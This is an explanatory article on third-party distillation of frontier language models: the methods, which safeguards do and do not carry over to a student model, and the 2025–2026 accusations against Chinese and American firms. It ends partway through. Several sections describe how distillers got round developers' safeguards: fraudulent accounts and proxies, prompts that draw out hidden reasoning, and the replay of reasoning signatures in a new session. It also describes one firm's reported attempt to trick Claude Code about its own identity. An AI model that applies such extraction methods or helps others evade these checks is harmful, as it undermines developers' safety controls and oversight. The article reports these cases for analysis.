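# Third-party distillation of frontier models and the loss of developer safeguards

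## How a model is copied through its answers, and where its safeguards sit

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models routinely use it, mostly to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A firm with access to a rival's model can also distil it by sending it questions, saving the answers and training a student on them. Third-party distillation is done by an organisation other than the teacher's developer, usually without that developer's permission.

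Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, train them to refuse dangerous requests, screen what goes in and out, and check who is using them. A rival that copies a model's abilities by training on its answers may not copy these protections. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on the answers of its Claude models, and warned that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Whether that is right depends on what one model can learn from text written by another.

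### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They worked with classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. For each class $i$ the network computes a score $z_i$, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

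$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, which is useful because the probabilities a good classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a network is very unlikely to label a garbage truck but far less likely still to label a carrot. That gap reflects something about how the network generalises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits are 10 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.000006, so the two wrong answers would have almost no influence on a student's training. At $T=5$ they are about 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07.

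The student trains to match these softened probabilities, using the same temperature. Where the correct label $c$ is available, a second term rewards the student for getting it right. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + \alpha\,\big(-\log q_c^{(1)}\big)$$

with $\alpha$ fairly small. The factor $T^2$ is there because the gradients from the soft targets shrink as $1/T^2$; without it, every change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

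On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller, unregularised one made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term that was much too low, the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits. Soft targets can therefore pass on behaviour that the training examples never show.

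### What remains when there is only text

A language model generates text by repeated classification. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. A developer with full access to the teacher can apply the 2015 recipe at every position. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that this requires the teacher's full next-token distribution and a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, common to both models. Companies that sell their best models through an API, the paid interface by which outside programs send prompts and receive answers, usually provide neither. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the field's usual terms, calling distillation white-box when the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities or internals and black-box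 when the developer has access only to its text.

What is now the usual black-box method comes from Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, who were trying to shrink translation systems. Their idea was to match the teacher's distribution over whole answers. For a prompt $x$ and possible answers $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

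The sum runs over every answer the model could conceivably write, so nobody can compute it. But it is an average under the teacher's own distribution, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)]$, and one can estimate an average by sampling. Every answer that comes back through an API is such a sample. Given $N$ prompts $x_i$ with one answer $y_i$ each, the loss becomes (up to a factor of $1/N$)

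$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} \log q_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<j})$$

and the teacher's probabilities have dropped out altogether. What remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning: adjust the student so that each token the teacher wrote becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *SODA* (2026) sets the problem up in the same way for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude, with the loss running over the tokens of the response and not those of the prompt. Kim and Rush themselves mostly trained on the teacher's single most probable translation, or an approximation to it, and not on random samples. This worked well even though that one translation held, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in their German–English experiments.

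A model's text answers carry less information than the probabilities behind them. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher model gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. A student model trained on the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, gets that number from one example, while a student trained on sampled labels would need about a million draws to see a 3 once. Distillers who work from text compensate by collecting many answers.

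### From prompts to a trained student

The routine is easiest to follow in projects that publish their methods. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the stages of such a pipeline. They built 31,600 examples for each variant and fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model on them. Their main teachers were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but the steps are much the same for a teacher reached through an API.

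The distiller first chooses the prompts, and this determines what is copied, since a teacher that gets only chemistry questions passes on mostly chemistry. Guha and colleagues compared questions people had written on forums and in contests with questions language models had written, either from scratch or from existing documents. No kind was clearly best, but using the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen for variety.

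Then the distiller collects answers. Sampling the teacher repeatedly on the same question can enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold, and Guha and colleagues found large gains from the extra data. The most valuable part of a reasoning model's output is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer, but companies typically hide the full trace from users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillers respond by asking for the reasoning outright or by submitting their own draft reasoning for the teacher to criticise and improve.

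The next step is to filter the answers. A script can compare a maths answer with a known solution, or run code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek filtered the training data for its R1 reasoning model. The company sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, using an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge some of the answers that fixed rules could not check. It also discarded reasoning traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Filtering may matter less than one would expect, since Guha and colleagues tried numerous ways of filtering answers and none significantly improved the student model.

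The last step is fine-tuning, which starts from a student model that has already been trained. Guha and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on 1.2 million examples of maths, code and science. The fine-tuned model scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 15.3 points above a distilled model of similar size that DeepSeek had released. Their best teacher, QwQ-32B, does worse than DeepSeek-R1 on their target benchmarks, so the strongest model is not necessarily the best one to copy.

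### The teacher as grader

A teacher can also mark the student's work. In reinforcement learning the student writes its own answers, and a score from outside determines which of them the training makes more likely. In the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, the student produces a group of answers to one prompt, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

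Answers above the group's average become more probable, and those below it become less probable. A few lines of code can compute $r_i$ for a sum, but they cannot check whether someone has converted an entire codebase to another programming language with every connected feature intact, an example from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). A distiller wants the strongest grader available for a job like that. Anthropic describes this kind of traffic, in which prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that it served as the reward model for another laboratory's training.

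*SODA* describes a black-box variant in which a separate network, the discriminator, scores whole answers in place of the teacher. In this adversarial game, the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student learns to produce answers that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the teacher's. CNAS adds that a rival can also use the teacher to remove duplicates and errors from data obtained elsewhere.

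Grading gives the rival considerable control over which of the teacher's standards reach the student, because the rival writes the rubric. A student rewarded for working code learns to write it, including code that the teacher would have declined to write.

### Weights, answers and permission

None of these methods gives the rival the teacher's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model immediately, with the effects of its safety training intact, although further fine-tuning can remove them. A distiller has a large file of text and must still provide a student model and the computing power to train it. The two threats call for different defences. CNAS notes that American companies have invested heavily in guarding their weights, and that distillation bypasses those defences because it needs only answers, which the companies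 sell.

Distillation is uncontroversial when a model's owner does it. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to turn small models from the Qwen family and Meta's open-weight Llama family into reasoning models in the style of R1. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Even *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, acknowledges that the technique is legitimate and useful in research.

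The terminology is not settled. The Frontier Model Forum describes authorised distillation as taking place inside a company or under a permissive licence, often with access to the teacher's probabilities or internal activations. It describes adversarial distillation as working covertly from outputs, often in breach of the owner's terms of use. CNAS reserves "adversarial" for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary, so the two documents have the same title but slightly different subjects. The more important difference for safety may be that an owner can put its small distilled model behind the same filters and account checks as its large one, while a rival has to build its own.

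### Where the safeguards sit

The protections around a commercial model sit in several places, and only one of them is the model.

| Layer | Where it sits | Can text carry it to a student? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the teacher's parameters | Yes, if the training data include refusals or other cautious answers |
| Input and output filters | In separate software on the developer's servers | No; at most the student learns to imitate the block messages |
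| Account checks | In sign-up, payment and regional rules | No |
| Misuse monitoring | In the developer's traffic logs, detection software and staff | No |
| Limits on release | In the developer's decisions about who gets the model, and in what form | No; the rival decides for its own model |

Filters outside a model can block many of its unsafe answers. DeepSeek's online service has what the company calls a risk control system, which compares each user query with a list of keywords. If one matches, the system sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a set of safety standards, and V3's verdict determines whether the service retracts the answer. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports tests of R1 with and without this system on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, with GPT-4o as judge. The system reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%. When the questions were wrapped in jailbreaks,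 which are prompts written to make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, the system reduced the share from 85.9% to 4.3%. It also made the service less useful by raising the rejection rate on the plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it locally gets the model without the risk control system.

If the teacher's service answers certain prompts with a stock apology, and the distiller keeps those apologies in the training data, the student may learn to apologise too. But this would be a learned behaviour in the student's parameters, which is the kind of behaviour jailbreaks target. The teacher's filter is a second check that runs outside the model, so it can catch an answer after a jailbreak has worked.

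Account checks and monitoring carry over to the student model even less. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, has tightened verification for the kinds of account fraudsters use most, and runs classifiers over its API traffic. These measures apply to customers and how they use the API, so an answer about sorting algorithms, for example, contains no trace of them. If the rival releases the student as an open-weight model, the rival can't check or monitor the people who run it either.

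Safety training is different because its results are text. A distiller who sends a teacher ten thousand dangerous requests and trains on the refusals should get a student that refuses more. It is less clear whether any of the safety training transfers when the distiller sends only harmless prompts. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers to refuse whenever a prompt contained a certain combination of common words, and to answer normally otherwise. They then distilled students on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions, with no examples of the triggered refusal in the data.

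The teachers refused 99% or 100% of the triggered prompts. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused between 0% and 3%. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5%, depending on the model, much as the digit classifier could recognise a 3 without having trained on one. Written answers did pass on some general knowledge. When the teachers had trained on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training on their written answers to the unrelated Dolly prompts raised the students' average on the hardest part of that test from 26.3% to 31.1%. Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that broad knowledge shifts the teacher's output slightly at many positions, while a conditional rule changes nothing where its condition is absent.

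A refusal to help with nerve agents is a conditional rule too, and a distiller who asks about calculus never meets the condition. I would not push the comparison too far,

 since the trigger was an arbitrary set of words, the refusal was one fixed sentence and the models were small. Real safety training covers far more ground, and some of it may colour ordinary answers with warnings and caveats, which text does carry. There is also an odder route. Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a teacher's traits passed to a student through nothing but strings of numbers, though only when both had started from the same base model. A rival that starts from a base model of its own cannot count on that.

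Anthropic's phrase about safeguards therefore covers two claims of different strength. The student model certainly does not inherit the filters, account checks and monitoring. By default, it also does not learn the original model's refusals, but the rival can change that by choosing other prompts or doing its own safety training.

### A worked example

DeepSeek's dataset has 804,745 examples, of which 395,285 are mathematics and 211,129 are code. If a rival collected a dataset with the same make-up and kept only the mathematics and code, it would have 606,414 examples. At the average lengths DeepSeek gives, about 6,100 tokens for mathematics and 7,400 for code, these would total roughly 4 billion tokens.

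Almost none of those tokens come from refusals. Questions about prime numbers or sorting routines give a model little reason to refuse, and if the teacher refused one by mistake, the filter for correct answers would remove the refusal.

Now take the requests that the teacher would refuse. The loss is a sum over the prompts in the dataset, and these requests are not in it. Imagine two teachers that give the same answers in maths and coding, one of which refuses every dangerous request while the other refuses none. They produce the same dataset, and therefore the same student. (Strictly, the answers must agree word for word. A teacher's other traits might leave faint marks on its mathematics, as in the experiments with strings of numbers.)

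Suppose instead that a thousand refusals of 50 tokens each remain in the training data. They make up 50,000 of 4 billion tokens, or one in 80,000. Nobody would design safety training that way, although a few examples can sometimes have a large effect in fine-tuning, so these refusals could still have some effect.

How the student handles a dangerous request then depends mostly on what its base model had learned and on any safety training the rival adds. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation can also weaken refusals the student already had, even when the training tasks are harmless.

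Suppose the teacher is R1 behind its risk control system. The rival's maths and coding prompts would rarely match a keyword, so this filter would rarely intervene while the rival collected answers, and the dataset would contain no record of it. A rival that wants the same protection has to write its own keyword list, pay for a second model to review the flagged conversations, and accept the extra rejections.

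## Who has been accused of copying whom, from 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported that it matched or beat the leading American models on a range of benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. Investors responded by wiping almost $1 trillion off AI-related technology shares in a single day. The next day, a White House adviser said on television that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. American companies and agencies have since accused at least eight Chinese companies of copying by name.

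### OpenAI and R1

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). The financial news site investingLive (2025) noted that the company declined to give details. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was less cautious and told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence". Fortune (2025) noted that he did not say what it was.

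The most specific early claim came from anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). They said that in the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft saw people taking a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API, and believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI, and the two companies began to investigate. Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund where DeepSeek began, did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. Even if the link is real, heavy use of an API shows only that someone collected answers, not what they did with them.

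In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used distillation to build its model, in breach of American companies' terms of use. According to the committee, DeepSeek staff used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels that hid who was paying. OpenAI, which supplied much of the technical detail, told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its protections to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also reported that the reasoning structures and phrasing of DeepSeek's R1 model resembled those of OpenAI's models.

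This accusation was fuller than the one in January, but hardly independent. The committee based its conclusion on meetings with American AI companies, and its main witness was the company that believed it had been copied. The committee published no traffic logs. The resemblance between the models is weak evidence by itself, because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's output, and any model trained on the web will pick up some of ChatGPT's traits.

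### DeepSeek's answer in *Nature*

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on the web and would have taken in any AI-generated text there.

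The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3-Base, the model on which it built R1, only on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data. However, DeepSeek said it had noticed that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learned from them.

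Reinforcement learning, the main step in R1's training, works best on a model that already guesses well. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that if the right answer is already among a model's fifteen most likely guesses, the training can move it to the top. A base model trained on many OpenAI answers from the web might start with better guesses, so R1 could have benefited from OpenAI's models even if nobody at DeepSeek had sent them a prompt.

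DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples, but OpenAI had also alleged that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models as graders and to clean data. The statement about web pages and e-books covers only the base model. DeepSeek also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for R1, and the statement does not cover where those examples came from.

DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper. According to *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay on Springer Nature's community site, the main text covers the data's origin in one sentence, and the 83 pages of supplementary material list how many maths problems and how much code DeepSeek used without giving their sources. OpenAI's access logs or DeepSeek's dataset could do much to settle the question, but neither is public.

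### Three reports in eleven days

OpenAI raised the subject again in a memo to the same House committee on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). In extracts from Reuters carried by The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which pass on requests and mask their origin. It added that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters.

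OpenAI made the memo public, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. A year earlier, OpenAI had written that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models. In the memo, it wrote that it had observed the accounts and knew about the code. But the passages that Bloomberg and Reuters quoted don't give the volume of traffic or explain how OpenAI tied the accounts to DeepSeek's staff.

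Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes frequent attempts to extract the abilities of Google's Gemini models. It attributes them to researchers and private companies around the world but names none. Its one case study covers a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which instructed Gemini to write its thinking in the same language as the user's question in order to draw out reasoning that Google normally shows only in summary. The questions ranged so widely that Google inferred an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning traces.

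Claims of this kind tend to become stronger as people repeat them. In written testimony to the House committee that April, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, listed Google among the American companies that had accused Chinese firms. Mahmood cited the threat report, which contains no accusation of distillation against any company or country. Mahmood also presented R1 as the product of a distillation attack, and pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek described using "external data", a phrase that could describe almost any data from outside the company.

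Anthropic's report of 23 February was the first to name companies and give numbers for each. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, a Shanghai company, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

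The basis for blaming each company varied:

- **DeepSeek.** Accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through metadata, the technical information attached to each request. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions.
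- **Moonshot.** The company used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the campaign harder to see as one operation. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The traffic concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools or operate a computer.
- **MiniMax.** Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

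MiniMax's quick switch to the new model is consistent with distillation, since a distiller wants the best available teacher, but many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on its first day. The metadata and the match with MiniMax's product plans are better evidence. Anthropic also cited matching IP addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from unnamed industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

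Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published no logs, addresses or account names, and the one sample prompt in its post only approximates the real ones. It did share technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. There are ordinary reasons to withhold such material from the public, since publishing it would show the accused how Anthropic caught them.

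### From the White House memo to Kimi K3

The American government made the accusation itself on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios argued that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at far lower cost, and that they could strip out guardrails. The memo came a few weeks before President Trump was due to visit Beijing.

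Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, in a 10 June letter to the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Reuters obtained the letter. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. The exchanges mainly involved software engineering and the reasoning that agents use for multi-step tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

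In July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using both Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July, and American technology shares had fallen in response. The company had not responded publicly to the accusation when IIPLA, an association of intellectual-property lawyers, wrote about the dispute.

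China's Ministry of Commerce responded in a statement, which a Georgetown University research centre translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). According to the translation's introductory note, the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second argument is a weaker defence when combined with the denial.

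The K3 accusation is hard to assess. Fable was only weeks old when K3 came out. Anthropic had also disabled it worldwide for part of that time, after the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, as Freifeld reports. Moonshot would have had to collect data from Fable quickly enough to use it in K3's fine-tuning. That is possible, but Anthropic did not mention Fable in its later account of Moonshot.

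### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in their joint advisory of 8 September, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies claim that these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

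The agencies list when each company copied, which American models it copied from, and often which skills it wanted. They say StepFun, for instance, drew on nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model. MiniMax even tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies single out Moonshot for taking significant amounts of Fable data for K3.

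The agencies do not show how they know any of this, and their passages on each company contain no logs, sample prompts or account counts. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025, but at least eight of the twelve, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and all four Claude models, came out after R1's release in January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not released until the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

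The most likely explanation is that "R1 and V3" includes the updated versions that DeepSeek released under those names during 2025, and that the dates are imprecise. If so, the list may be accurate, but most of it has no bearing on the original accusation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI to build the R1 of January 2025. Moonshot's list has a different problem because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its answers doesn't require fraud or break a regional ban.

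China responded within two days. Its foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the claims groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said China would take countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

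Neither ministry's reply, as reported, addresses particular accounts, dates or models. The argument that distillation is common practice also does not address the accusers' main allegation, that the distillers used false identities and stolen payment cards.

### Anthropic's second report

Anthropic published far more detail the same month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. Five of them are also in the agencies' advisory. Xiaomi and SenseTime are new, while StepFun is missing. These are the volumes that Anthropic has alleged in its two public reports:

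| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
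| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two do not add up to 180 million. If no more than 28.8 million exchanges had taken place by 5 June, at least 122 million followed in the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. This is just about consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic gives, provided traffic stayed close to that peak for most of the summer. It is also possible that Anthropic later attributed more of the spring traffic to Alibaba.

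Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering, and then converted the results into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Companies that rent access from the same proxy service can look like one customer, so Anthropic has to tell them apart by what they send.

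Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek singled out customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and relayed some of their requests.

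Both companies also found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic hides. Claude's API replaces the raw reasoning with a signature that the system can use to look up the original later in the conversation. They saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

Outsiders have a better chance of testing the allegation of relaying than any of the others, because the relaying left traces with third parties. Anthropic describes several of the affected customers without naming them. One was an engineer building internal software for a large Chinese state company, and another was an IT operator whose requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database. These customers, or anyone else who kept the answers they received, could in principle compare them with Claude's.

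The totals of 23 million and 12.1 million exchanges include any that were relayed for paying customers, whether or not they ended up in a training set.

The same caution applies to Zhipu's traffic. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days in what it calls a cleaner, which used Claude to tidy up reasoning traces that Zhipu had already captured. Most of the other exchanges from that period were also for cleaning. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to another American laboratory's top model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly as the grader. Anthropic does not name the other model, but it could be GPT-5.5, from which the agencies claim Z.AI distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026.

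Anthropic also states that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. It says that Zhipu targeted Fable, while Moonshot's relayed traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and less capable line. So Anthropic, which owns Fable, has not publicly backed the government's claim about K3, though one would expect it to do so in this report. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out, or Moonshot may have got Fable's answers from a reseller.

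The remaining cases show how loosely the word "distillation" can apply. The phone maker Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude, using more than 1,500 accounts, to produce better training data. Anthropic says Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one model to attract these conversations. SenseTime trained partly on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, which collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company with no visible link to its parent to set up a proxy service that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers from this choice of products that MiniMax created the service to harvest users' exchanges with those models.

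### Copying between American companies

The clearest admission so far concerns two American companies, xAI and OpenAI. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, testified in a federal court in California in 2026 in his lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit structure. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk first replied that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt took that as a yes, Musk answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*.

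Musk gave a one-word answer under cross-examination and did not say which OpenAI models xAI had used, how many answers it had collected or whether it had broken OpenAI's terms to get them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports that people in the industry had long assumed American laboratories distil one another's models to keep up, and treats the testimony as confirming this in at least one case.

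xAI is thus on every side of the dispute. Mahmood lists it among the companies that have accused Chinese firms of distillation, and the agencies include its Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied. The testimony gives some support to China's charge of a double standard. It does not show that xAI used fake accounts or hid where its requests came from, which is what Anthropic alleges against the Chinese companies.

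### How well each case is documented

A case in the table below counts as admitted if someone who speaks for the accused has acknowledged it. It counts as documented by the accuser if the accuser has published how the copying worked and how much traffic it involved. Outsiders still cannot check who was behind the copying in these documented cases. All other cases count as asserted.

| Alleged copier | Source model or company | What is public | Grade |
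|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | OpenAI | Musk's answer in court, with no details | Admitted, in part |
| DeepSeek, for the original R1 | OpenAI | Methods, but no volumes or logs; DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples and acknowledges OpenAI text in its web data | Asserted |
| DeepSeek, after R1 | OpenAI | Hidden routing and automated collection, in the 2026 memo | Asserted |
| Unnamed | Gemini | One instruction and a count of over 100,000 prompts, from Google Threat Intelligence Group | Documented by the accuser |
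| DeepSeek | Claude | Methods and volumes in two reports by Anthropic | Documented by the accuser |
| Moonshot | Claude Opus | Methods and volumes, including the relayed customer requests | Documented by the accuser |
| Moonshot, for Kimi K3 | Claude Fable | Statements by the White House and by the NSA, CISA and FBI | Asserted |
| MiniMax | Claude | Method, timing and volume, in the February report | Documented by the accuser |
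| Alibaba | Claude | Method, volumes and the Qwen versions that used the data | Documented by the accuser |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Claude | Method, volume and number of accounts | Documented by the accuser |
| Xiaomi | Claude | Method, volume and number of accounts | Documented by the accuser |
| SenseTime | Claude | Purchase of transcripts, with no volume | Asserted |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT | Dates and a list of nine models, from the agencies | Asserted |

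## Three views of what the copying means for safety

Even if every accusation in the table were proved, people would still disagree about what the copying means for safety. American developers and officials argue that it spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards developers put around them. Chinese officials and some researchers who build open models consider distillation a routine technique and think the accusers exaggerate its importance. Others doubt that stopping distillation would contain the abilities for long, and would put more of the effort elsewhere.

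### Dangerous abilities without safeguards

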